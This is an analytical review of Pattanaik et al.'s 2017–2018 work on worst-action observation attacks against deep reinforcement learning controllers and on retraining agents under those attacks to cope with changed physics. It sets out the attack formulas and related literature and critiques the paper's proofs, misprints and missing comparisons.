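# Worst-action adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and training against them (Pattanaik et al., 2018)

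## What is an attack on an agent's observations, and what was known in 2017?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is about neural networks that learn to control a system by trial and error, and how small errors planted in their input can make them fail. Anay Pattanaik, Zhenyi Tang, Shuijing Liu, Gautham Bommannan and Girish Chowdhary of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign wrote the paper and posted the full text on 11 December 2017. A three-page extended abstract, Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018), followed at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in Stockholm in July 2018.

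Pattanaik et al. (2018) claim that an attack designed to push the agent toward its worst available action does more damage than an earlier, simpler attack. They also claim that agents retrained under this attack cope better when the physics of their environment changes, for instance when a cart gets heavier or a pole longer. Either claim could be true without the other, because a more damaging attack isn't necessarily more useful for training.

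### The agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by rewarding it for what it does instead of showing it correct answers. Cart-pole, one of the paper's four test problems, is a simple example. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The state is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. The observation is what the agent receives, normally the same four numbers. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, a push left or right, and receives a reward of 1 if the pole is still balanced.

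The return is the total reward from an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Pattanaik and colleagues used 0.99. With that discount factor, an agent that keeps the pole up for 200 steps earns a return of about 87, and one that drops it after ten steps earns about 9.6.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A Q-value measures how good a single action is in a given state. It is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterward. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right. Pushing the cart right, back under the pole, might have a Q-value of 82, and pushing it left a Q-value of 80 (the figures are invented). The gap is small because a competent agent can correct one bad push at the next step, though it can't correct a long run of them.

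A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action in a given state. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the overestimates compound. Double deep Q-learning (DDQN), which the paper uses for cart-pole and another small problem, Mountain Car, reduces this by having one network pick the next action and a slowly updated copy, the target network, estimate its value. Once trained, the agent computes the Q-values for what it observes and takes the action with the highest one.

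That only works with a short list of actions. The paper's other two problems, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, are simulated robots with one leg and two legs respectively, and their actions are joint torques that can take any value in a range. For these the paper uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks: an actor that takes a state and outputs an action, and a critic that takes a state and an action and outputs a Q-value. The critic learns from rewards much as a DQN does. The actor's weights θ are updated in the direction that increases the critic's estimate, ∇ₐQ(s, a)·∇_θμ(s), where μ(s) is the actor's action. After training, the actor can run without the critic, but an attacker can use the critic to estimate how bad any given action would be.

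### The attack

An observation attack makes a small change to the observation before it reaches the agent. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right, and the attacker alters the four numbers so that they describe a pole leaning slightly to the left. The agent has no other source of information, so it pushes the cart left. This moves the cart out from under the pole, and the lean gets worse. The attacker has not touched the cart, the pole, the reward or the motor.

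The standard way of finding a harmful change came from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the input, θ is the network's weights, and the loss J measures how far the output is from a target y, such as the correct label. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to lower the loss. FGSM instead computes the gradient with respect to the input, which takes only one backward pass through the network. It then uses the sign of each component of the gradient to move the corresponding component of x by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

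Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes should matter. If the output is roughly a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by ε·m·n. The small changes add up, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. A typical Atari-playing agent of the period took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, while a cart-pole agent takes in four. This reasoning suggested that agents reading images would be especially vulnerable, and it was far from obvious that a controller reading a few physical quantities would be nearly as fragile.

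The same paper made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and a different group of co-authors had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, but finding each attacked image required a lot of computation. FGSM was fast enough to generate new attacked images throughout training, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut an image classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of comparable size to the training images barely helped.

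How much the attacker may change an observation depends on the perturbation budget, ε, and on how the change is measured. Under an l∞ budget, no single input may change by more than ε, and if the loss is close to linear, the best step is the FGSM step above. An l2 budget instead limits the length of the whole perturbation, √(η₁² + … + η_d²), and the best step under the same condition follows the gradient, which changes each input in proportion to its effect on the loss. With ε = 0.1 in cart-pole, for example, an l∞ attacker can shift all four numbers by 0.1 each, while an l2 attacker can shift one number by 0.1 or all four by 0.05. Pattanaik and colleagues use an l2 budget.

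Pattanaik et al. also give their attacker the agent's own networks and the true current state, which is usually called white-box access. An outsider trying to sabotage a deployed robot would seldom have it. The assumption isn't a problem for retraining, because whoever trains the agent already has its networks.

### Attacks on game-playing agents

Work on attacking reinforcement learning was less than a year old when the paper appeared. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) traces it to a report by Behzadan and Munir from early that year. The report showed that altering an agent's observations could change its actions, and could disrupt its learning if the attack ran throughout training.

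Pattanaik and colleagues compared their attacks with the one in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to every frame seen by agents trained on four Atari games, with a loss that rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and that choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so for these agents they first used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q (the invented values of 82 and 80 become 0.88 and 0.12). An l∞ budget of 0.001, on pixel values between 0 and 1, often cut the agent's return by half or more, even though a change that small is lost when the picture is stored in the usual 8 bits. They also tested attackers who had no access to the agent's network and computed perturbations on a substitute they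 had trained. These attacks did less damage, but still a good deal in most games.

Attacking every frame is unnecessary, and two groups looked for better timing. One of them, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured at each step how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst, and attacked only when the difference was large. In Pong, this happens when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, this attack did as much harm as attacking every frame while perturbing about a quarter of the steps. Their second attack aimed to steer the agent to a state the attacker chose. They used a video-prediction model and a planner to find a sequence of actions leading there, then perturbed the observation at each step to make the agent take the next action in the sequence. This succeeded more than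 70% of the time in three of the five games, for target states up to 40 steps away.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's estimate of its expected return to decide when to attack, and tested this only on Pong. Perturbing only the frames where the estimate passed a threshold took about 120 injections an episode and was very effective, whereas 125 injections at regular intervals did little. Kos and Song also retrained their agents under random noise and under FGSM, and reported as a preliminary result that the retrained agents could withstand FGSM attacks, including some larger than those they had trained on. This was adversarial training of a reinforcement learning agent before Pattanaik and colleagues, but its goal was resistance to further attacks. No one in this line of work was studying robustness to changes in the physical system,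 such as a heavier cart.

### Training for changed physics

Control engineers had studied for decades what happens when a real machine differs from the model used to tune its controller, such as when a cart is heavier than expected. H∞ control, a branch of control theory, aims to limit the effects of such differences. It treats any error in the model as a disturbance pushing on the system, and designs the controller for the worst disturbance.

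Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, carried this over to learning agents. They set up a game between an actor, which looks for the best control, and a "disturbing" agent, which looks for the most harmful push. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they trained a controller to swing up a simulated pendulum weighing 1 kg. The controller still succeeded when they tripled the weight and raised the friction thirtyfold. A controller trained with standard reinforcement learning needed fewer swings on the original pendulum but failed on the altered one.

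*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) varied the physics directly. It ran the agent on many simulated models with different masses, frictions and joint properties, then updated the agent using only the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst tenth. In tests on the hopper, agents trained on a single torso mass fell over at slightly different masses, while the agent trained on the varied models stayed up across the whole range tested. The method requires someone to decide beforehand which parameters might vary, and by how much.

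Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid drawing up that list. They returned to the idea of a disturber and gave it its own neural network. In their version of the cart and pendulum, this opponent pushes on the pendulum and earns exactly what the agent loses. The agent and the opponent take turns learning, each while the other is frozen. They reported that the resulting agents coped better than ordinary agents with changed mass and friction, and earned more on four of the five robots even when nothing was changed.

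Pattanaik and colleagues shared the aim of this work but disliked its game between two learning players, because, they argued, the equilibrium is usually hard to find. Their own adversary does not need to learn. It uses the agent's existing networks to compute a misleading observation, which causes the agent to put itself in bad situations. The idea is neat, but unlike the older methods, it assumes that practice with false observations prepares an agent for changes in its physical environment. When the cart gets heavier, the agent still observes it correctly but its pushes have an unfamiliar effect, whereas an observation attack changes only what the agent sees. This connection is not self-evident, and Pattanaik and colleagues left its theoretical basis to future work.

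In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford also used gradient-based perturbations during training, then tested the agents on altered mass and friction. Their agents read joint angles and velocities, so their attack also worked on low-dimensional inputs. Because these inputs are different physical quantities on different scales, they used the full gradient instead of FGSM's fixed step. Their loss was the squared size of the agent's action, on the theory that large actions lead to instability. Pattanaik and colleagues called this a heuristic in an undated poster on their own work, *Harnessing Adversarial Attacks to Improve Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

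The Stanford results were encouraging, but they varied so much from run to run that Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each type and compared only the best. Agents trained with randomly varied physics did nearly as well as those trained with adversarially chosen physics, and the researchers said it was unclear whether choosing the physics adversarially helped substantially. In their published experiments, they perturbed the true state and the physical parameters. They left out their results on false observations for lack of space.

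Pattanaik and colleagues criticized earlier attacks on game-playing agents for making no use of the agent's own value estimates and for targeting only agents that look at images. The criticism about images was fair, apart from the Stanford work, but the one about values was too strong. Kos and Song used the value estimate to time their attack. When Lin and colleagues attacked, they steered the agent toward its least-preferred action, which for a DQN agent is the action with the lowest Q-value. The goal of forcing the worst action had therefore been published by March 2017. Nobody had yet tried several candidate perturbations, looked up the Q-value of the action each one would cause, and kept the most harmful.

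## How does the attack steer an agent toward its worst action, and how much damage did it do?

Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the "worst" possible action in its current state, which is the action with the lowest Q-value. Attacks on image classifiers usually count as successful if they cause any wrong label, but the paper points out that a trained agent's Q-values also rank its possible mistakes.

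The attack only works if the Q-values are roughly right. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the agent has trained long enough for that, and acknowledge that this had not been proven in general for neural networks. They also restrict the definition to algorithms that learn a value function, and give DDPG and A3C (the algorithm that Kos and Song attacked) as examples. A3C doesn't really fit, because it learns only V(s), the value of a state, which doesn't rank actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, explain that V(s) is a poor substitute because an attacker can look for a false observation with a low value, but the action the agent takes in response may be harmless in its true state.

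The definition also ignores later attacks. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent behaves normally after the action, but this attacker interferes again at the next step. Choosing the worst action at every step therefore may not produce the worst episode, which is why *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) calls the attack a first-order approximation of an optimal one.

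### The objective

Like Huang and colleagues, the attacker first turns a DDQN agent's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. Write s for the true state, ŝ for the false observation and π(a | ŝ) for the resulting probability of action a. The attacker then minimises the cross-entropy

J(ŝ) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log π(aᵢ | ŝ),

where p is the distribution of actions that the attacker wants. All of its weight is on the worst action, a_w, so only one term remains:

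J(ŝ) = −log π(a_w | ŝ).

The original equation for p has a misprint. It assigns probability 1 "if a_w = 1", which makes no sense for an action. The same line appears in the conference abstract and the poster. *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an anonymised document for a later conference submission, gives the corrected condition, a = a_w.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that minimising J gives the optimal attack. The short proof is that −log π falls as π rises, so J is lowest when the probability of the worst action is highest. This is correct, but it shows only that the paper's objective matches its definition of an optimal attack.

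The 2019 version attempts a broader proof, covering a softmax of any temperature and any measure of divergence between the two distributions. It concludes that the attack lowers the agent's value to the lowest Q-value available in the state. The proof assumes that the attacker can find an observation at which the worst action has probability exactly 1, but a softmax of finite Q-values never reaches 1. It also leaves out the perturbation budget, and with a small budget the attacker may be unable to make the agent take the worst action.

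The same document argues against the untargeted objective of Huang and colleagues, which makes the best action less likely but ignores which action replaces it. In an invented example, three actions have true Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the actions probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. An untargeted attacker chooses the first because it makes the best action less likely. The agent then takes the second action, which is almost as good, and loses 0.1. A worst-action attacker minimizes J, which is 3.0 for the first perturbation and 0.69 for the second, so it chooses the second. The agent then takes the third action and loses 2.0.

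However, minimising J can also lead the attacker to choose the less harmful perturbation. Suppose the two perturbations instead give probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, and of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. J is lower for the first, but the agent still takes its best action and loses nothing, whereas it would lose 0.1 under the second. The attacker can avoid this mistake by checking which action the agent would take, and two of the three attacks in the paper include such a check.

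### Three ways to search

Naive sampling needs neither a gradient nor J. At each time step, the attacker draws random perturbations, scales them by ε and adds each one to the true state. For each candidate, the attacker finds the action the agent would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the true state. The agent then receives the candidate whose action has the lowest value. If no candidate lowers the value, the sensible choice is to leave the observation unchanged, although the printed algorithm doesn't cover this case. The general method draws the noise from a beta distribution, but Pattanaik et al. chose parameters that made it uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

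The gradient-based attack replaces the random directions with a single calculated one. The attacker computes the gradient of J at the true state and scales it to length 1, which gives a direction g. The attacker then draws many step lengths nᵢ between 0 and 1 and forms the candidates

ŝᵢ = s − ε·nᵢ·g.

The attack checks each candidate as in naive sampling and keeps the most harmful one. The printed algorithm leaves ε out of this step, as does the 2019 supplement. Taken literally, the algorithm would let the attacker move the observation by a length of up to 1, whatever the budget. Pattanaik et al. scaled every state variable to lie between 0 and 1, so such a move could span a variable's entire range. The omission looks like a mistake, because the algorithm takes ε as an input but never uses it.

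Sampling many step lengths makes sense because a gradient is only reliable close to the point where the attacker computed it. An agent might switch to its worst action after a step of 0.3ε and back to a good one after 0.8ε, so a single full step, as in FGSM, would overshoot the worst action.

The third attack is plain gradient descent on J, which Pattanaik et al. call stochastic gradient descent. The attacker takes as many steps as the other attacks draw samples and uses the final observation without checking the value of the action it causes. Zhang and colleagues later credited Pattanaik et al. with "multi-step gradient descent", which describes this attack, but the one that Pattanaik et al. found strongest and then used for training computes one gradient per time step.

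### The attack experiments

Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attacks on cart-pole and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On each task they attacked a DDQN agent and a simpler agent built on radial basis functions, and plotted the return against the size of the perturbation. They report that the gradient-based attack did the most damage, followed by naive sampling. Plain gradient descent and Huang and colleagues' attack did less damage.

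It is hard to say how much damage the attacks did. Pattanaik et al. write that the attacks "severely degrade" performance, but they published only curves, with no table of returns, and didn't state how many runs the curves average. They also normalised both axes, so a return of 1 is the agent's average without an attack, and a perturbation of 1 is the maximum possible value of the state. Normalising returns this way is straightforward for cart-pole but puzzling for Mountain Car, where the agent receives −1 for every step it takes to reach the goal. Dividing by the unattacked return would turn a worse result into a larger number. For example, −400 divided by −100 is 4. They must have rescaled these returns in some other way, which they don't describe.

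The ranking is more informative, because the four attacks differ in two respects.

| Attack | Source of the perturbation | Checks the Q-value in the true state | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | One gradient of J, many step lengths | Yes | Most |
| Naive sampling | Random noise | Yes | Second |
| Plain gradient descent | Repeated gradients of J | No | Less than both |
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient of the untargeted loss | No | Less than both |

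The attacks with a value check did more damage than those without one. Naive sampling, which doesn't use the new objective, did more damage than gradient descent on that objective. This suggests that the check, combined with trying many perturbations, mattered more than the choice of loss. Poor step sizes could also explain why gradient descent did less damage, but the paper gives neither its step size nor a reason for the result.

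Cart-pole has only two actions, so making the best action less likely makes the worst one more likely by the same amount. With two actions, the gradients of both losses are multiples of ∇ₛ(Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_w)), where a* is the best action, and they give the same direction once the attacker has scaled them to length 1. Any advantage over the attack of Huang and colleagues on cart-pole must therefore come from the step rule and the repeated value check. The argument in the 2019 supplement is consistent with this, since it shows only that the untargeted attack can never do better than the optimal one and does not rule out a tie.

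Mountain Car has three actions, push left, push right and coast, so the two objectives can lead to different actions there. An untargeted attacker might make the car coast when a push in the wrong direction would do more harm. Testing whether this matters in practice would require combining the untargeted loss with the same sampled step lengths and value check, a comparison Pattanaik et al. didn't run. Their results support the claim that the gradient-based attack as a whole beats the older one, but not that the worst-action objective is the reason.

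### Why did the radial-basis agents resist better?

The radial-basis agents lost less of their return than the DDQN agents. A radial-basis agent covers the state space with bell-shaped bumps and computes each Q-value, without a deep network, as a weighted sum of the bumps' heights at the current state. For cart-pole, Pattanaik and colleagues divided each variable into three bins and gave the bumps a variance of 2/3², or a standard deviation of about 0.47. Because each variable runs only from 0 to 1, each bump spreads over much of the range, and the Q-values should change gradually from one state to the next.

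The authors suggest that this smoothness protected the agents. Their deep networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear in the input. The authors say such functions may be "jerky", so that a small perturbation is enough to change the action. They didn't test this explanation, for example by attacking a deep network with smooth units.

Smoothness alone probably isn't the right quantity anyway. If the Q-values are close to linear around the true state, the shortest perturbation that makes the agent rank the worst action above the best has length

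(Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_w)) / ‖∇ₛ(Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_w))‖.

If the gap between the Q-values is 2, an attacker would need a shift of 0.05 to reverse the ranking when the slope is 40, and a shift of 0.2 when the slope is 10. Whether a function is smooth or piecewise linear doesn't determine how steep it is. Measuring the ratio of gap to slope for both kinds of agent would have been a direct test.

Russo and Proutiere later proved a result that seems to support the smoothness explanation. They showed that an attack can lower the agent's value by at most

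2Lε/(1 − γ) · (R + γ‖V‖),

where L measures how quickly the agent's action probabilities change with the state, R is the largest possible reward and ‖V‖ is the largest value of any state. But the bound is about a smooth policy, and a Q-learning agent doesn't have one, even if its Q-values are smooth. It always takes the top-ranked action, so the probability of an action jumps from 0 to 1 where the ranking changes. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, as in cart-pole, it comes to 20,000·Lε, while the most an agent can lose is 100. It is informative only if Lε is below 0.005.

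There are more mundane explanations for the result. On cart-pole, the DDQN agents trained for 50,000 steps and the radial-basis agents for 40,000. On Mountain Car, the DDQN agents trained for 40,000 steps and the radial-basis agents for 60,000. Pattanaik et al. also note that radial-basis learning typically doesn't use a target network or experience replay, which reuses stored transitions. The normalisation could also be hiding a difference in skill. An agent that can barely balance the pole has little return to lose, so its curve would stay close to 1 under attack, and the paper gives no unattacked returns for the radial-basis agents.

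### The version for continuous actions

With DDPG there is no list of actions to turn into probabilities, so the attacker tries to lower the critic's estimate directly, again with one gradient direction, many step lengths and a value check. Pattanaik and colleagues give the gradient as

∇ₛQ = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂U)·(∂U/∂s),

where U is the actor's action. The first term should not be there. A false observation ŝ changes the action to U(ŝ), but the robot is still in state s, so the attacker should be lowering Q(s, U(ŝ)). The printed gradient instead lowers Q(ŝ, U(ŝ)), the value the agent would have if it really were in state ŝ.

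Zhang and colleagues identified this "glitch" and found that correcting the gradient made the attack more successful. They also noted that the later sampling step does evaluate the right quantity, Q(s, U(ŝ)). That step can reject useless candidates, but the attack still fails if every candidate lies in a useless direction.

An invented example, which comes from neither paper, shows how bad this can get. Let the state be (x, y), let the actor choose the action a = x, and let the critic be

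Q = −(a − x)² + 10y.

The actor is perfect, since a = x gives the highest Q-value in every state. The variable y affects the state's value but not the action. At the false observation (x̂, ŷ), the original method evaluates −(x̂ − x̂)² + 10ŷ, which equals 10ŷ. Its gradient is (0, 10), so every candidate lowers ŷ and leaves x̂ unchanged. The agent therefore takes the same action however many step lengths the attacker tries. Naive sampling would do better, because almost any random perturbation changes x̂.

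The corrected objective is −(x̂ − x)² + 10y, with the true x and y held fixed. It depends on the right variable, but its derivative with respect to x̂ is −2(x̂ − x), which is zero at the true observation, so an attacker who starts there has no direction to follow. This happens whenever the actor has already found the best action, unless that action is at the limit of the allowed range, because the slope at a maximum is zero. The attacker therefore needs to start slightly away from the true state. At x̂ = x + 0.01 the derivative is −0.02, and descending from there moves x̂ away from x until the perturbation reaches its limit, ε, and the agent loses ε². Real actors are seldom perfect, so their gradient at the true state is more likely to be small than exactly zero.

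Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in a different calculation, when they searched for the observation that changes the agent's action the most. They added random noise to the gradient steps to move the search away from its starting point.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) later used the corrected form. It gives a further reason for keeping the true state fixed inside Q, which is that the critic may generalise poorly to states it has never seen, making the optimisation less stable. The paper reports that its version converges in a few iterations, within 10 milliseconds. The corrected attack still needs a good critic because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a poorly trained one gives the attacker no useful direction. A poorly trained critic would also make the value check unreliable.

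The paper contains no attack curve for DDPG, although summaries often say it demonstrated the attack on DDPG agents. The extended abstract and poster don't contain one either. They show the same four comparisons of DDQN and radial-basis agents on cart-pole and Mountain Car. The hopper and Half-Cheetah appear only in the retraining experiments, so Pattanaik and colleagues never showed how much damage their DDPG attack did before they trained agents against it.

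## Does training under attack help an agent cope with a changed environment?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* also uses the attack for training. Pattanaik and colleagues start with a vanilla agent, which has learned its task with default physics and no attack. They then continue training it in the same environment while applying the gradient-based attack, the strongest in their tests, to its observation at every time step.

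### The retraining procedure

Each time step of retraining has four parts:

1. The attacker uses the true state s and the agent's current networks to compute a false observation ŝ.
2. The agent chooses its action from ŝ.
3. The environment carries out the action from the true state s and returns a reward and the next true state s′.
4. The agent updates its networks by the ordinary DDQN or DDPG rule.

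The attacker always works from the latest networks, so the attack changes as the agent learns.

The pseudocode doesn't specify what the agent stores in step 4. DDQN and DDPG both store past transitions and train on random samples of them. A stored transition could begin with either s or ŝ, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

If the agent stores the true state, the record (s, a, r, s′) accurately describes what action a does in state s, and Q-learning can use it no matter why the agent chose that action. The correct Q-values are the same as without an attack, and the attack only changes which situations the agent practises. On cart-pole, wrong pushes make the pole lean further than a competent agent would allow, and the agent learns to recover from there.

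If the agent stores the false observation instead, it learns what tends to happen when it acts on that observation. The same observation can then correspond to several true states, so the agent has to find actions that work reasonably well in all of them. This is closer to the adversarial training of image classifiers. Either version might help with changed physics, but for different reasons, and the paper doesn't make clear which version its experiments used.

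### The tests with changed physics

Pattanaik and colleagues changed the physics of the tasks and compared the retrained agents' returns with those of vanilla agents. They mention no attack during these tests. On cart-pole they varied the mass of the cart and the length of the pole together, and on Mountain Car they varied the engine's power together with another parameter. They ran similar tests on the hopper and Half-Cheetah, using DDPG agents trained for one million and two million steps. The perturbation budget during retraining was 0.03 for the hopper and 0.05 for Half-Cheetah, but they don't give one for the other two tasks.

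Pattanaik et al. averaged the return of 100 episodes over four random seeds for each combination of parameters. They criticised Mandlekar and colleagues for comparing only the best agents of each type, and averaging is fairer. But one failed run out of four would lower an average by about a quarter, and Pattanaik et al. don't report how much the seeds differed.

The results appear only as colour maps, one for the vanilla agent and one for the retrained agent. On cart-pole, Pattanaik et al. report a significant improvement in return. The vanilla agent's map looks uniform on the scale they used, so they added a "zoomed" version in the appendix. They also report higher returns for the two robots, but don't describe where on the maps the gains occur. The extended abstract keeps only the maps for Mountain Car and the hopper.

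In Mountain Car, retraining helped where good driving could decide the outcome. These cases lie around the map's diagonal, where the engine is barely strong enough to climb out. When the engine is weaker, retraining makes no difference because the car lacks the power to climb out. When it is much stronger, the car reaches the goal easily anyway.

However, a higher return with changed physics doesn't necessarily show robustness, because the retrained agent may simply be better at the task. Pattanaik et al. also report high returns at the default parameters after retraining. Suppose a vanilla agent scores 150 with the normal cart and 100 with a heavy one, while a retrained agent scores 200 and 150 (the figures are invented). The retrained agent scores higher with the heavy cart, but both agents lose 50 points when the cart gets heavier. Separating skill from robustness would require the returns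 at the default setting, or a vanilla agent that starts out equally good.

Pattanaik et al. try to rule out longer training as a source of extra skill by stating that both agents trained for exactly the same number of steps. They also state that they retrained the vanilla network for as many steps as its original training. Both statements can be true if the vanilla agent used for comparison also trained for that many additional steps without an attack, but Pattanaik et al. don't describe such a run.

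The size of the physical changes also matters. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) used much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier work because standard reinforcement learning already coped with smaller ones. A standard agent that fails after a small change may therefore be a weak baseline.

### The argument from risk

Pattanaik and colleagues justify their method with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which measures how well an agent does in its worst cases. Write G(π, T) for the expected return of policy π in an environment with physics T. An ordinary robust objective would maximise the average of G over all the environments the agent might meet. CVaR averages only over the worst share α:

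CVaR(π) = E[G(π, T) | G(π, T) ≤ β], with β chosen so that P(G(π, T) ≤ β) = α.

Suppose a cart's mass can take ten equally likely values, and an agent earns returns of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 across them. Its average return is 55, but its CVaR for the worst fifth, which is the average of its two lowest returns, is only 15. An agent that earns 45 with every mass has a lower average but a much higher CVaR of 45. EPOpt trains agents to maximize CVaR.

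Retraining, by contrast, uses only one environment, so G(π, T) has a single value. The average over the worst fifth then equals the overall average, and maximising CVaR is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pattanaik et al. connect retraining to CVaR by arguing that the attacker makes the agent sample its worst trajectories directly. But a bad run caused by false observations isn't a sample of what would happen with a heavier cart. It may not resemble the agent's worst runs with the normal cart either, because without an attack the agent might never make those mistakes.

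They also state, without deriving it, that a larger attack corresponds to a higher α. This looks backwards if α means the same as in the formula, because setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, which should correspond to no attack, and a more extreme worst case has a smaller α.

*Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* contains two further results. One is a recursion for the value of a state under continued attack:

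V(s) = min over ŝ of { R(s) + γ·E[V(s′) | s, a(ŝ)] },

where R(s) is the reward and a(ŝ) is the action the agent considers best at ŝ. Unlike an ordinary Q-value, this value takes later attacks into account. The other result concerns a version of Q-learning for a finite number of states, which moves Q(s, a) toward

R(s) + γ·min over ŝ′ of Q(s′, a(ŝ′)).

The supplement gives a proof that this rule converges. However, its retraining pseudocode still uses the ordinary DDQN rule, which assumes that the agent will take its best action at s′. The proof therefore doesn't cover the pseudocode.

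The proof also has a gap. It requires that a small change in the Q-values cause only a small change in the target, but a small change can switch the agent's action and so change the target by a large amount. Suppose that in s′ a push to the left is worth 10 and a push to the right is worth 0. At a nearby observation, the agent's Q-values are 5.00 for left and 4.99 for right. If the attacker shows the agent this observation, it still pushes left, and the target uses 10. If the 4.99 rises to 5.01, the agent pushes right and the target uses 0. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the set of actions the attacker can cause as fixed. The rule may still converge, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

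Both results describe an attacker who alters observations while the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. Even a complete proof would therefore not show whether training under attack helps an agent cope with changed physics.

### What false observations can imitate

Under an observation attack, as Zhang and colleagues formalise it, the next state follows the distribution

p(· | s, π(ŝ)).

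The attacker can change the action π(ŝ) only to one the agent would take at some observation within the budget, and the physics, p, stay the same. A heavier cart changes p, and with it the outcome of every action.

The two problems still overlap. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, classes altered actions among the perturbations of an environment's dynamics, and an observation attack reaches the environment as an altered action. A simplified cart shows how far this goes. Suppose each push changes the speed of a 1 kg cart by 0.2 metres per second. On a 2 kg cart, the same push changes it by only 0.1. An attacker can't produce a change of 0.1 in a single step, since every push is worth either 0.2 or −0.2. But if the attacker reverses a quarter of the pushes, their average effect in the intended direction is

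0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Over many steps, training under attack could resemble training with a heavier cart, although the motion would be less regular. It can't resemble training with a lighter cart, because each push on a 0.5 kg cart has an effect of 0.4, and no mixture of 0.2 and −0.2 averages 0.4. The attack also can't directly imitate a longer pole, which falls at a different rate whichever way the agent pushes.

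By this reasoning, training under attack should help most when the agent's actions have less effect than usual. The Mountain Car result fits this prediction, because an agent that regularly loses some of its pushes has to build up extra momentum, which it also needs when the engine is weak. Pattanaik and colleagues didn't examine how the car's driving changed, so this is only a possible explanation.

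*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) connects the two problems in another way. An ordinary attack first computes an altered observation, and a separate function then changes the environment to match it. If the attack would show the agent a pole leaning to the left, the simulator tilts the pole that way. The agent then sees its situation correctly and has to recover from a physical disturbance. This method is closer to the original aim, but it needs a simulator that can put the environment into the required state.

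### The missing comparisons

Pattanaik and colleagues compared their retrained agents only with vanilla agents. The easiest additional test would have been to retrain agents under random observation noise of the same size. Noise also leads an agent into unfamiliar situations, so it might produce much of the same benefit. Kos and Song had already trained agents with random noise. Retraining under Huang and colleagues' attack would have tested the assumption that links the paper's two claims, that a more damaging attack makes for better training.

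The paper also does not compare its method with those built for changed physics, such as EPOpt or the learned opponent of Pinto et al. Pinto et al. had already run tests with changed physics on Half-Cheetah and the hopper. A comparison on the same settings would have shown whether training on false observations is a useful substitute for training with physical disturbances, or only better than training without attacks.

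Pattanaik et al. also don't report how the retrained agents perform under attack. That result would help explain the gains. If the agents still failed under attack but handled a heavier cart better, their improvement probably came from practising recovery. If they also resisted the attack, they might have learned to rely less on small differences in the observation.

### Later evidence

Later authors sometimes treated the benefit as established. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work as demonstrating that training under observation attacks makes agents robust to parameter changes. Their own experiment tested attacks that alter the agent's actions in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Under one version of the attack, the average reward of ordinary agents fell from 2.21 to 0.74, while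 agents trained against it scored 2.39. The lander's physics did not change, so this result shows resistance to a familiar attack, not to a changed environment.

The evidence is better for training against physical disturbances. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reviews methods that follow Pinto and colleagues in training an agent against an opponent that disturbs the dynamics. It notes that these methods also improve performance when friction or mass changes.

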